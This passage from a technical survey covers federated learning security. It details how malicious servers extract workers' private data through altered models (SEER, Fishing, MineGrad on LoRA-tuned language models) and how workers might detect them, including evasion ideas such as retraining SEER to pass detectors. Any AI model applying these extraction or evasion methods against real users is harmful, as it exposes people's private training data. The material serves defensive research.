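A valid convergence proof would rule out any attack, known or unknown, that permanently stops learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a detailed convergence proof for asynchronous ByzSGD, in which workers combine several models and run no checks. For the synchronous version, which uses the checks, they promise a full proof in the appendix. There they call it "trivial" to show that training makes progress between gather steps, but they don't show it.

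The appendix claims that the gradients of models that pass the Lipschitz check stay below a limit that depends on the length of the model. Together with the assumption that the loss rises steeply far from the origin, this limit is meant to keep the model's length from growing without bound during training. But uphill and old models can also satisfy the limit, so satisfying it doesn't show that an accepted model helps training.

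The argument that honest servers' models converge is circular because it relies on the workers' gradients shrinking to zero, which is close to what the proof is supposed to establish. A mini-batch gradient is also usually nonzero even at the minimum. The LiuBei paper states a convergence rate of √((n_w − f_w)/(n_w T²)), but this expression doesn't contain the number of training steps, so it cannot describe how quickly the loss falls.

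Part of the argument looks repairable. The radius of the distance check is proportional to the learning rate, which the proofs assume falls to zero. If gradients stay bounded and T is fixed, the radius also shrinks to zero, so any model a worker accepts ends up close to its local estimate. A complete proof would also have to show that workers keep accepting honest models, which is difficult because a falling learning rate pushes honest values of k above the limit in LiuBei's Lipschitz check.

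## Detecting models altered to extract workers' data

A malicious server may need to send only one altered model to extract a worker's data, whereas sabotaging training usually takes many, because later honest updates can repair the damage from one. Once the worker uploads an update computed on an altered model, the server can reconstruct training examples from it, and the worker cannot undo the leak. The worker therefore has to finish its tests before it uploads anything. It can safely compute the gradient first, because the server cannot see the gradient until it is uploaded.

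A server that alters a model to extract data may not need the model to learn. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) describe an attack that makes no attempt to preserve accuracy. They argue that federated training usually runs unwatched in the background, for example while a phone charges at night, and that low accuracy is normal early in training. By the time anyone notices that the model is useless, the server may already have the data. Other attacks are designed to pass inspection, so the altered model has to look normal.

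### How a gradient reveals an example

Suppose a neuron with weights w and bias b computes w·x + b for an input x and passes the result on if it is positive. If δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to this sum, the gradient for the weights is δx and the gradient for the bias is δ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. For example, if x = (0.2, 0.7) and δ = 3, the gradients are (0.6, 2.1) and 3, and dividing them gives (0.2, 0.7).

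A mini-batch normally hides its examples because their gradients add up. If a second example, (0.8, 0.1), activates the same neuron with δ = 1, the totals are (1.4, 2.2) and 4. The division then gives (0.35, 0.55), which is neither example. Data-extraction attacks alter the model to undo this mixing, and they leave different traces:

| What the server does | Trace | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer | Extra parameters | Compare the architecture with the agreed one |
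| Edits weights by hand | Patterns that training does not produce | Inspect filters and neurons |
| Suppresses the gradients of all examples but one | One example dominates the gradient | D-SNR |
| Trains the weights for extraction | Unusual losses and gradients | Compare with an earlier trusted model |

### Added layers

The Robbing the Fed attack inserts a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives the whole input, at the front of the network. All the layer's neurons measure the same feature, such as brightness, but with different thresholds.

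Suppose the thresholds are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and a batch has three images with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The neuron with the highest threshold responds only to the brightest image, so its gradients reveal that image. The neuron with the middle threshold responds to the two brightest images. Subtracting the first neuron's gradients from the second's leaves only the image with brightness 0.5. The server makes the next layer treat all these neurons alike, so that the brightest image's contribution cancels exactly. With enough neurons, the server can separate most of a batch this way.

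A worker can detect the extra layer by comparing the architecture with the one everyone agreed on. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that standard software already does much of this. When a worker loads the server's weights into its own copy of the network, PyTorch and TensorFlow either report an error or ignore the extra layer. This protection fails if the server also supplies the code that defines the network.

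### Hand-edited weights

A server can use the network's existing fully connected layers instead of adding new ones. In image classifiers, these come after convolutional layers, which transform the image by sliding small filters over it. Some attacks therefore set the filters to pass the image through unchanged. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) note in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that this means editing about 98% of the weights of the image classifier ResNet-18.

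A filter that passes the image through has a single nonzero entry. To look for one, the worker can divide the largest absolute entry of each first-layer filter by the sum of the absolute values of the others. This ratio is 0.125 for nine equal entries and infinite for a single nonzero entry. It was below 0.3 for every filter in the 12 networks that Garov and colleagues measured, none of which had been altered by hand. An attacker could lower the ratio by making the other entries nonzero, but this would distort the image.

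Newer attacks don't need the image to pass through unchanged. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover the inputs to a fully connected layer deep in the network, then search for the simplest image that would produce them. Their attack adds no layers and can reconstruct images from batches of 256, although they tested it only on four-layer networks. The attack still gives the neurons in a fully connected layer identical weights and staggered thresholds, a pattern that training would practically never produce.

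Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose a test for such patterns. For every fully connected layer, the worker calculates:

- the average distance between the neurons' weight vectors, which is zero if all neurons are identical
- the rank of the weight matrix as a share of the highest possible rank, which falls if some neurons are multiples or combinations of others
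- the entropy of the weights, which is low if the layer uses only a few different values
- whether the biases are in perfect order or evenly spaced

One suspicious result is enough to reject the model. The test should catch ARES, but Gong and colleagues tried their attack only against other kinds of defence, such as adding noise to gradients.

Parts of this test look easy to evade. The printed formula for the biases checks only for increasing order, but the biases in this kind of attack decrease. A server could also shuffle the neurons without changing how the network works. Small random changes to the weights would defeat the distance measure. With 512 weights per neuron, changes of about 0.00004 per weight raise the average distance above the standard threshold of 0.001. The rank and entropy measures might still catch such a model, but Carletti and colleagues do not report testing these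 evasions.

### When one example dominates the gradient

In an attack called Fishing, the server edits the model's last layer so that nearly all of the batch's gradient comes from one example. The server can then reconstruct that example as if the worker had trained on it alone.

To detect this, Garov and colleagues introduced the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR). The worker computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. Let n_i be the length of example i's gradient in one layer. For that layer, the ratio is

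max n_i / (Σ n_i − max n_i)

which is the length of the longest gradient divided by the total length of all the others. D-SNR is the highest ratio in any fully connected or convolutional layer.

If four examples have gradients of length 1, the ratio of the longest gradient's length to the combined length of the others is 1/3, or about 0.33. If the lengths are 100, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/3, or about 33. Wang and Li use an alarm threshold of 1, the point at which one gradient is as long as all the others combined.

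An unaltered model can also exceed this threshold. Suppose a well-trained model classifies 63 of 64 images correctly, each with a gradient of length 0.01, and gets one badly wrong, with a gradient of length 5. The ratio is then about 7.9. Garov and colleagues consider such an alarm desirable, because the update does expose that image. A high D-SNR therefore shows that an update is vulnerable, not that the server is malicious. With two examples in a batch, the ratio is always at least 1, so a worker that uses batches of this size would never upload anything.

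Garov and colleagues compared several attacks on 100 batches of 128 images from CIFAR-10. They counted an attack as undetected if it passed both D-SNR and the filter test:

| Attack | Successful extractions | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing, strongest setting | 77% | 4% |
| Fishing, second strongest | 63% | 8% |
| Fishing, second weakest | 52% | 4% |
| Fishing, weakest | 8% | 1% |
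| LOKI, which adds layers and sends workers different models | 100% | 0% |
| SEER | 90% | 90% |

Weakening the Fishing attack did not help the attacker much. Suppressing the other images' gradients less lowered the D-SNR, but those gradients then obscured the target image again.

### Many examples at once

D-SNR can miss an attack that exposes the whole batch. Suppose an inserted layer gives each of four examples its own neuron, and each example's gradient has length 1. The layer's ratio is 0.33, as in an honest model, yet the server can recover all four examples. D-SNR misses this attack because it only measures whether one example dominates a whole layer, and here each example uses a separate part of the layer.

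Wang and Li confirmed this on ResNet-18 by running Robbing the Fed with 128 neurons in the inserted layer. The altered weights formed an obvious repeating pattern, but D-SNR stayed close to zero in every layer they monitored. They add that the D-SNR calculation may not have included the inserted layer. Either way, workers have to run D-SNR alongside the architecture and weight tests.

### SEER

SEER, the attack that Garov and colleagues designed, replaces hand editing with training. The server first chooses a property that usually singles out one image, such as being the brightest in its batch. Using auxiliary data similar to the workers' data, it then trains three components together:

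- the shared model that it will send to workers
- a secret linear map that compresses a gradient and reduces the contributions of all other images to almost nothing
- a reconstructor that turns what is left into the selected image

A small example shows why D-SNR misses this. Suppose three images have the gradients (5, 0), (7, 0) and (6, 2). Their lengths are 5, 7 and about 6.3, so the ratio is about 0.62, which doesn't trigger an alarm. The gradients add up to (18, 2). If the server's secret map keeps only the second number, the server gets 2, which comes entirely from the third image. In a real network the gradient has millions of numbers, and the worker doesn't know which combination of them to examine.

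In the main CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests, with batches of 64 to 512 images, SEER recovered a recognisable image from 87% to 99% of batches. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, it succeeded with 82% of 64-image batches. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 41% and 61%. Preparing the attack for the CIFAR datasets took up to seven days on one graphics processor.

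Garov and colleagues write of SEER that they "see no clear ways to detect it currently", but add that more mature techniques may succeed. Wang and Li attribute a stronger claim to them, that SEER alone is effective, stealthy and undetectable.

### Whether SEER works in realistic training

Wang and Li argue that SEER is a minor threat in practice because it depends on batch normalisation and on workers taking a single training step before they upload.

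Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread over the whole mini-batch. This makes each image's gradient depend on the other images, so the model can respond to the brightest image in the batch, whatever its absolute brightness. Without this dependence, the server has to set a fixed brightness threshold in advance and hope that exactly one image passes it. If each of B images passes with probability 1/B, the chance of exactly one passing is

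(1 − 1/B)^(B−1)

which is about 37% for B = 64 and approaches 1/e, also about 37%, for larger batches. Wang and Li note that many modern networks use other kinds of normalisation, which treat each image separately, and that batch normalisation can work poorly in federated learning anyway.

Wang and Li conclude that SEER would be ineffective on networks without batch normalisation, but their own limit of a 37% success rate per batch does not support this. At that rate, a server that tries five batches has a 90% chance of getting at least one image. The real success rate without batch normalisation is unknown, because Wang and Li report no experiment with SEER. Garov and colleagues tested a version that relies less on comparisons within the batch. It still succeeded on 54% to 62% of batches, but the network they tested it on used batch normalisation.

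The argument about local training is that workers who take several steps quickly overwrite the server's preparation of the model. Wang and Li cite an experiment by Garov and colleagues in which SEER's success rate fell from 94% to 6% after five rounds of ordinary training, though it was still 89% after three. The server kept using its original decoder, and Garov and colleagues expect that retraining the decoder each round would improve the attack's results.

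That experiment also differs from a worker taking several local steps. In the experiment, the server received a gradient computed after the model had changed. A worker that takes five local steps uploads their combined effect, which includes the first gradient, computed on the altered model itself. Mixing in later gradients should make decoding harder, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

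Local training does not stop every data-extraction attack. ARES, an attack by Gong and colleagues, estimates an average gradient by dividing the total change in the worker's model by the learning rate and the number of local training rounds. In tests on skin images with local batches of 8, ARES still gave better reconstructions than the Robbing the Fed attack.

### A short warm-up before training

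Wang and Li also propose a detector, although they think it may not be strictly necessary. Before normal training, the worker takes five gradient steps on 128 of its own examples. It records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in a few layers that attacks often target, such as the first and last fully connected layers. To catch SEER, it also records the outputs of up to three batch normalisation layers.

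After each step, the worker compares every new value x with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the earlier ones:

Z = (x − μ)/σ

The worker rejects the model if any Z-score exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, if a layer's average weight has so far had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a new value of 0.15 gives Z = 5. The warm-up took less than a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. Unlike tests that need an earlier model, this one also works for a phone that takes part only once.

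The evidence for this detector is very limited. Wang and Li show detection results for only one attack, Fishing, which D-SNR already detects easily. The altered model produced a Z-score of about 98 billion for one layer's biases. The highest score they report for an honest model at a comparable stage is 9.44, but honest scores rose to nearly 4,000 over a longer training run. Some of the altered model's scores, such as 2,160 for the weights of a fully connected layer, are within the range of those honest scores.

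Wang and Li do not state their threshold or report how often the detector misses attacks or rejects honest models. They also show no results for SEER, although they included the batch normalisation measurements specifically to catch it. The huge scores may partly reflect how little history the worker has after one step, since Z grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

### Comparing the model with the last trusted one

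Carletti and colleagues provide much better evidence that workers can detect SEER. Their worker keeps the model from the last round it joined and compares it with the newly received model on its own data. This is somewhat similar to the Lipschitz check, which compares gradients at two models. When the server sent a SEER model in the middle of training, accuracy on the worker's data collapsed.

The loss test calculates the loss of every local example under both models. In the standard settings, it rejects the received model if at least two of these are true:

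- the largest loss exceeds 10 and is more than ten times the old maximum
- more than 10% of examples have losses over three standard deviations above the old mean
- the 95th percentile of the losses has more than tripled
- the standard deviation divided by the mean has grown by more than half

A separate test tracks the lengths of the examples' gradients, because SEER makes them unusually short. The worker rejects the model if at least two of these three things happen: the average length falls by more than half, the standard deviation falls by more than a fifth, or the average falls below a tenth of its old value. For example, if the average drops from 2 to 0.15, the first and third have happened, so the worker rejects the model.

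Carletti and colleagues' combined tests caught every altered model in experiments with SEER, another learned attack called Geminio and two hand-edited attacks. The experiments used five image datasets and groups of 10 or 100 workers, with ten runs per setup. Noise in the loss mattered less than Garov and colleagues had expected. They had argued that monitoring the loss was unlikely to work, because a single worker's loss is noisy and an attack needs only one round.

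The false rejection rate varied much more. It was at most 7.3% in most setups, but reached 24.3% and 33.9% in two setups with ten workers. The loss test caused most of the false rejections, probably because a model that a worker has just trained on its own small dataset fits those examples unusually well. If the 95th percentile of the loss was 0.01, a rise to just 0.03 under an honest global model would triple it. With more cautious thresholds, the two highest rates fell to 3.7% and 4.1%, and the detection rate stayed close to 100%.

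A worker that skips rounds compares the model it receives with an older one. When only 30% of workers took part in each round, the tests still separated altered from honest models almost perfectly. A worker taking part for the first time compares against a randomly initialised model, which is a weaker reference. Garov and colleagues note that attacks often come in the first round.

For ResNet-18 on a data-centre graphics processor, the weight test took 0.16 seconds, the loss test 1.4 seconds and the gradient test 10.5 seconds. The gradient test takes longest because it computes a separate gradient for every example under both models. All three tests would take much longer on a phone.

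### What to do after a rejection

A worker's response to an alarm matters almost as much as the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector misses 1% of altered models, independently each time, and the server sends one in each of 200 rounds. A worker that skips only the rounds in which it detects an attack has an 87% chance of missing at least one altered model. If it instead leaves permanently after the first detection, that chance falls to 1%.

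But, as with LiuBei's checks, false rejections make it impractical for a worker to leave the server after a single rejection. At a false rejection rate of 4%, it would leave an honest server after 25 rounds on average. The worker could instead stop uploading after a rejection until someone has examined the model. It should keep a copy of the rejected model, because the server may send a normal one in the next round.

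### Fine-tuning language models

MineGrad targets low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning large models. The worker leaves the original model unchanged and trains only two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to the original weights. It uploads only the gradients of these matrices, which should reveal less about its data than the gradient of the whole model would.

The server in this attack supplies a pretrained model and LoRA matrices, both altered so that each column of the gradient for B, one of the LoRA matrices, contains almost exactly one token (a word or part of a word). For single texts of 16 tokens, Sami and colleagues recovered nearly all of the text from three of the four language models in their main tests. With 64 texts per batch, they still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens.

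MineGrad leaves obvious traces in the model. The vectors that encode each token's position contain values around 100, while word embeddings usually lie between −1 and 1. Several weight matrices contain only zeros, and the classifier puts almost every text in the same class with near certainty. A worker could discover this by running the model on a few examples before training. Sami and colleagues expect many workers not to check, and they leave versions of the attack that preserve normal training to future work.

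Detectors designed for image classifiers need changes before they work here. LoRA normally starts with its B matrix set to zero, so the neuron-distance test by Carletti and colleagues would reject every honest LoRA model in the first round unless the worker excludes that matrix. A worker also has no earlier trusted model if the server supplied the pretrained one. Wang and Li list attention layers, a central part of language models, among the layers to monitor, but they show results only for an image classifier. Nobody appears to have tested a worker-side detector against MineGrad.

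A server may also be able to extract text without altering anything. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) studies a server that follows the protocol and only analyses the gradients it receives. *TIGER* (2026) also takes this approach for language models, and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) does so for images. Both point out that workers who inspect the models they receive may detect alterations. Tests for tampering cannot detect these passive attacks, but a worker can use D-SNR to check whether one example dominates its update.

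### Attackers who know the tests

Only D-SNR and the filter test have been tried against attacks designed to pass them. Weakened versions of Fishing mostly stopped working before they became undetectable. But every successful SEER attack passed both tests, so neither is enough against an attacker who knows them.

Neither Wang and Li nor Carletti and colleagues report testing their detectors against an attacker who knew how the detectors worked. Carletti and colleagues also designed their loss and gradient tests after studying how SEER and Geminio behave, so perfect detection of those two attacks is weak evidence that the tests would detect others.

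SEER could probably be adapted to pass the detector. Its training objective rewards only good reconstruction and suppression of the other images. The server could add the ordinary classification loss and a penalty for gradients much shorter than those of the last honest model. It could also run the detector on its auxiliary data and continue training until the altered model passes. With the standard thresholds, the average gradient could shrink by 40% without counting as suspicious. Such a model might be worse at extracting data, but nobody appears to have measured the trade-off.

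Other attacks from 2026 provide no evidence either way. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that workers use the received model without checking it. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes several ways to edit weights or biases for workers that upload a single gradient. To test a detector convincingly, researchers would give the attacker the detector's code and thresholds, let the attacker retrain the model to evade detection, and then measure how much data still leaks.

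## Comparing copies and verifying the aggregation

A worker that inspects only its own copy of the model cannot tell whether other workers received the same one. A server can extract one worker's data by sending that worker an honest model and altering only the copies it sends to everyone else. Workers can detect this by comparing copies. To verify that the server combined their updates correctly, they also need evidence of the computation itself.

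### How different models defeat secure aggregation

In a common design of secure aggregation, each pair of workers shares a secret random number, called a mask. One worker adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three workers have the updates 2, 3 and 5. The mask is 10 for workers 1 and 2, 4 for workers 1 and 3, and 7 for workers 2 and 3. The workers send 2 + 10 + 4 = 16, 3 − 10 + 7 = 0 and 5 − 4 − 7 = −6. The masks hide the individual updates but cancel in the sum, which is 10.

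*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can get around this. The server sends the normal model to its target and a "dead" model to everyone else. The dead model's ReLU units always output zero, so its gradient is zero whatever the data. If workers 1 and 2 receive the dead model, the sum is 5, which is worker 3's update. The attack works with any number of workers and even against a perfect secure aggregation protocol, because the server manipulates what goes into the sum.

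The workers with the dead model can easily notice that their gradients are zero. If they refuse to continue, too few workers remain for the server to remove the masks. But Pasquini and colleagues also describe a stealthier version, in which the server suppresses the gradient of just two parameters in the other workers' models. Gradients from an unaltered model also contain many zeros, so two more are hard to notice. The server trains the target's copy so that those two parameters have a nonzero gradient only if a particular image is in the batch. It can then tell whether the target trained on that image, and in tests it was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images.

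### Comparing hashes

Workers can expose such a server by sending each other cryptographic hashes of the models they received. Each hash is only 32 bytes, and changing any part of the model changes the hash. All workers that use the same server in the same round should have identical copies, so this check needs no threshold, and noisy gradients don't cause it to reject an honest server's model.

In federated learning, however, workers usually communicate only through the server, which could replace the hashes it relays. Workers therefore have to sign their hashes, and they need one another's public keys from a source the server doesn't control. Exchanging hashes also adds a round of communication, which is a problem for phones that may soon disconnect. Pasquini and colleagues note that workers can sometimes combine this exchange with the setup of secure aggregation.

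A worker needs to compare hashes with only a small random sample of other workers. Suppose the server singles out one target and controls a third of a large pool of workers, which will confirm any hash for it. If the target compares its hash with those of ten random workers, the chance that the server controls all ten is about 1 in 59,000.

The comparison doesn't work across LiuBei's servers, because honest servers there may have slightly different models and therefore completely different hashes.

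### Masks that cancel only if the models match

Workers can also prevent the attack without exchanging hashes. The secure aggregation paper *Flamingo* (2023) suggests that each worker append the hash of the model it received to the seed that generates its masks. Two workers then get the same mask only if they have the same model.

In the example, workers 1 and 2 have the dead model, so their shared mask still cancels. But worker 1 adds 4 for its pair with worker 3, while worker 3 subtracts a different number, say 9. Similarly, worker 2 adds 7 and worker 3 subtracts, say, 1. The server gets 5 + (4 − 9) + (7 − 1) = 6. It can't work out worker 3's update from this sum because it can't predict the leftover masks.

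This requires no extra messages and only one hash per worker, although workers still need trustworthy public keys. It protects the data but, unlike signed hashes, gives workers no evidence that the server cheated. It also doesn't suit asynchronous protocols that deliberately add up updates computed on different models. Pasquini and colleagues call an efficient solution for such cases an open problem.

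Neither method helps if the server sends the same altered model to every worker. Secure aggregation may not protect the workers' data in that case either. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which a malicious server reconstructs the data from the aggregated gradients alone. Workers therefore also need to check that the model they all received is correct.

### Checking a sum with homomorphic hashes

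A homomorphic hash lets workers check a sum without seeing the numbers in it. A toy version is H(x) = 2^x. The hashes of 2, 3 and 5 are 4, 8 and 32, and their product is 1,024, which is the hash of 10. Anyone with the three hashes can therefore check that 10 is the correct sum.

Real schemes use arithmetic that makes it infeasible to recover the number from its hash. They can also condense a whole update into one short hash, so the extra traffic is small. The main overhead for the worker is computation, with roughly one exponentiation per parameter to hash its own update and another per parameter to hash the sum.

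Workers first publish commitments, which fix their hashes without revealing them, and open these once everyone has committed. If workers instead published their hashes one after another, a dishonest worker could wait for the others and then choose a hash that fits whatever sum the server wants to announce.

*VerifyNet* and *VeriFL*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, introduced this approach to federated learning. According to *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026), a later protocol, LightVeriFL, saves computation by verifying several rounds in one batch. But a worker that checks only every ten rounds may upload several updates computed on a forged model before it detects the forgery, which is too late if the server is trying to extract the worker's data.

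Several of these schemes have had security problems:

- *VerSA* describes an attack on an earlier scheme's verification method that recovered 98% of the encrypted local models within 21 hours.
- Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, repaired a flaw in the original VeriFL protocol.
- *EIFL* (2026) criticises schemes that require all workers to share a secret, which a single dishonest worker could pass to the server.

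*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) uses a method for workers with separate keys. Each worker attaches a tag to its update, and the tags can be combined into one that verifies the sum of the updates.

All of these schemes require workers to apply the verified sum to the model themselves. Pasquini and colleagues point out that verifying the sum is meaningless if only the server updates the model, because the server can still send out a model that doesn't match the sum. A phone that joins for a single round can't apply the sum itself because it doesn't have the previous model.

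### Zero-knowledge proofs of aggregation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In the system of Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, a round works as follows:

1. Each worker commits to every parameter of its update, signs the commitments and sends them to the server along with the update.
2. The server adds up the updates and generates a proof that the sum matches the signed commitments.
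3. The workers verify the proof before they train on the new model.

This is slow, with commitments taking 10 to 20 minutes to create for the image classifier ResNet18 and 25 to 45 minutes for ResNet34. For ResNet50, the server needed about 55 minutes to generate the proof, and verifying it took about half as long. In another version, the computers that maintain a blockchain verify the proof. Workers only look up a hash, but they have to wait for the blockchain entry to become final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin.

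For a plain sum, homomorphic hashes provide similar assurance to proofs with much less computation. Proofs are more useful when the server is supposed to apply a robust rule, which a hash of the sum cannot verify.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* has the server prove that it filtered and averaged the workers' updates correctly, without revealing which updates it excluded. Workers scale their updates to the same length and publish commitments to them on a public bulletin board. The server adds the scaled updates to get a reference direction, excludes any update that points too far away from it, and averages the rest at their original lengths.

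The filter has to be simple because sorting and other common steps of robust aggregation rules take a lot of computation to prove. Across three datasets and six attacks, its accuracy still averaged only 2.7 percentage points below that of attack-free training, compared with 2.8 for the coordinate-wise median. An earlier method by the same group averaged 1.8 points below, but it is impractical to prove.

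The paper estimates the time each round would take on a cloud server:

| Parameters | Workers | Generating the proof | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

Verification time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of workers. If that holds at larger scales, verification with 20 workers would take about 18 minutes for a model the size of ResNet-200 and about two weeks for one the size of Covenant-72B. For ResNet-200, the verifier would also have to download roughly 40 gigabytes of commitments per round. Proofs of this kind therefore suit small models and infrequent rounds, such as when a few hospitals train a model together.

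The server in this design sees every update, so the proof doesn't protect the workers' data from it. *PRoVeFL* instead encrypts the updates and uses two servers that check each other's work against the workers' commitments. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its share of the decryption, and the round stops. This protection fails if both servers are malicious.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment runs a program in a protected area of a computer, where the computer's owner cannot read or change the program's data. The hardware can use remote attestation to prove to others which program is running.

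In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the operator first publishes the program's code and hash for anyone to audit. The hardware then produces a signed statement, called a quote, about the program it is running. Each client checks the quote before sending any data. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a federated learning system for agriculture in which the quote also covers the operating system's kernel and boot settings. The attested program can sign the model with a key that the quote authenticates, so that clients can link the model they receive to that program.

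The worker only has to verify signatures and compare hashes, which takes little time even for large models. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that aggregation in trusted hardware requires less work from clients than secure multiparty computation, the cryptographic alternative.

Trusted hardware also makes MDA compatible with secure aggregation, because an attested program can read the individual updates and apply MDA while keeping them hidden from the operator. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) extends this idea by computing the gradients inside the protected environment too, which allows larger models but requires workers to upload their data in encrypted form.

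Workers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way to read the protected memory. Someone also has to audit the published code, since a quote identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. The operator still controls the program's connections and can withhold updates or, without further safeguards, restart the program with an old model.

### Repeating the computation with a referee

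Another way to check a computation is to have several machines perform it and compare the results. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, developed a way to settle disagreements without a third party having to repeat everything. If two machines that ran the same training job report different results, a referee with little computing power proceeds as follows:

1. It asks both machines for hashes of their checkpoints, the saved states of the training run, and finds the first pair that differs.
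2. The machines rerun the part just before that point with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement down to one training step.
3. They send hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. The referee checks the inputs and, if necessary, recomputes that one operation to see which machine is wrong.

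With 20 checkpoints at each level, three levels cover a run of 8,000 steps, and the machines repeat less than 6% of the work. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The final result is correct if at least one machine is honest, whereas LiuBei needs three honest servers out of four.

Honest machines must produce exactly the same bits, but ordinary graphics processors often don't. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different processors add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. On a data-centre processor, the library increased training time by 67% for a language model with about a billion parameters and by 312% for a much smaller one. It supports only 32-bit numbers and one processor per machine. Running everything twice also doubles the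 total work, but a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself.

Arun and colleagues measured these overheads for training and inference, not for aggregation by parameter servers. Combining updates takes much less computation, so disputes should be easier to settle. But the servers would first have to agree on exactly which updates to combine, the kind of coordination LiuBei was designed to avoid. The method also can't check the workers' training in federated learning, because the referee needs access to the training data.

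With only one server, workers could use a spot check that takes less work but isn't part of Verde. Each worker would sign its update in a way that lets the server later prove that any single number came from that update. A worker could then pick 300 random parameters, ask the server for every worker's values, and recompute the averages. If the server had altered 1% of all parameters, the check would have a 95% chance of detecting it. It would almost certainly miss a change to two parameters among millions, and it would expose a small part of every worker's update.

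### What correct aggregation leaves open

Verified aggregation shows that the server combined the submitted updates as agreed, but not that the updates were sound. With plain averaging, a server that controls a single worker can still spoil the model through that worker's update, and the proof of correct aggregation would be valid.

A verified filter reduces this risk but may still let harmful updates through. The filter in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* compares only the directions of updates. With the threshold used in the paper's timing tests, an update may point up to 25 degrees away from the reference. The server restores the original lengths before averaging, so the rule as printed would let one extremely long update dominate the result.

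A proof also doesn't show that the server included every update, unless the scheme covers participation. If nobody knows how many updates there should be, a correct average of 19 looks as valid as one of 20, so workers in *zkFL* have to know whose commitments to expect. The bulletin board in the 2026 scheme addresses this more directly, because verifiers check the proof against all valid submissions published before a deadline. This works only if nobody can delete entries from the board and the server can't keep workers from posting to it.

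*FedPoP* (2025) lets a worker prove that it took part in training. Generating the proof takes about 0.06 seconds, and the scheme adds one round of communication to secure aggregation. The proof doesn't show that the server included the other workers.

The table matches each suspicion to a check that can settle it.

| Suspicion | Suitable check | What workers must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The server sends different models to different workers | Signed hashes of the received models | The source of the public keys |
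| The server reports a wrong sum | Homomorphic hashes or commitments | The cryptography, if workers apply the sum themselves |
| The server does not apply the agreed robust rule | Zero-knowledge proof or attested hardware | The cryptography, or the chip's manufacturer |
| Two servers disagree about a result | Re-execution with a referee | At least one of the servers |
| The server leaves out updates | Proof covering a public list of submissions | The bulletin board |
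| A worker submits a harmful update | None of these; a robust rule can limit the damage | The declared number of Byzantine workers |
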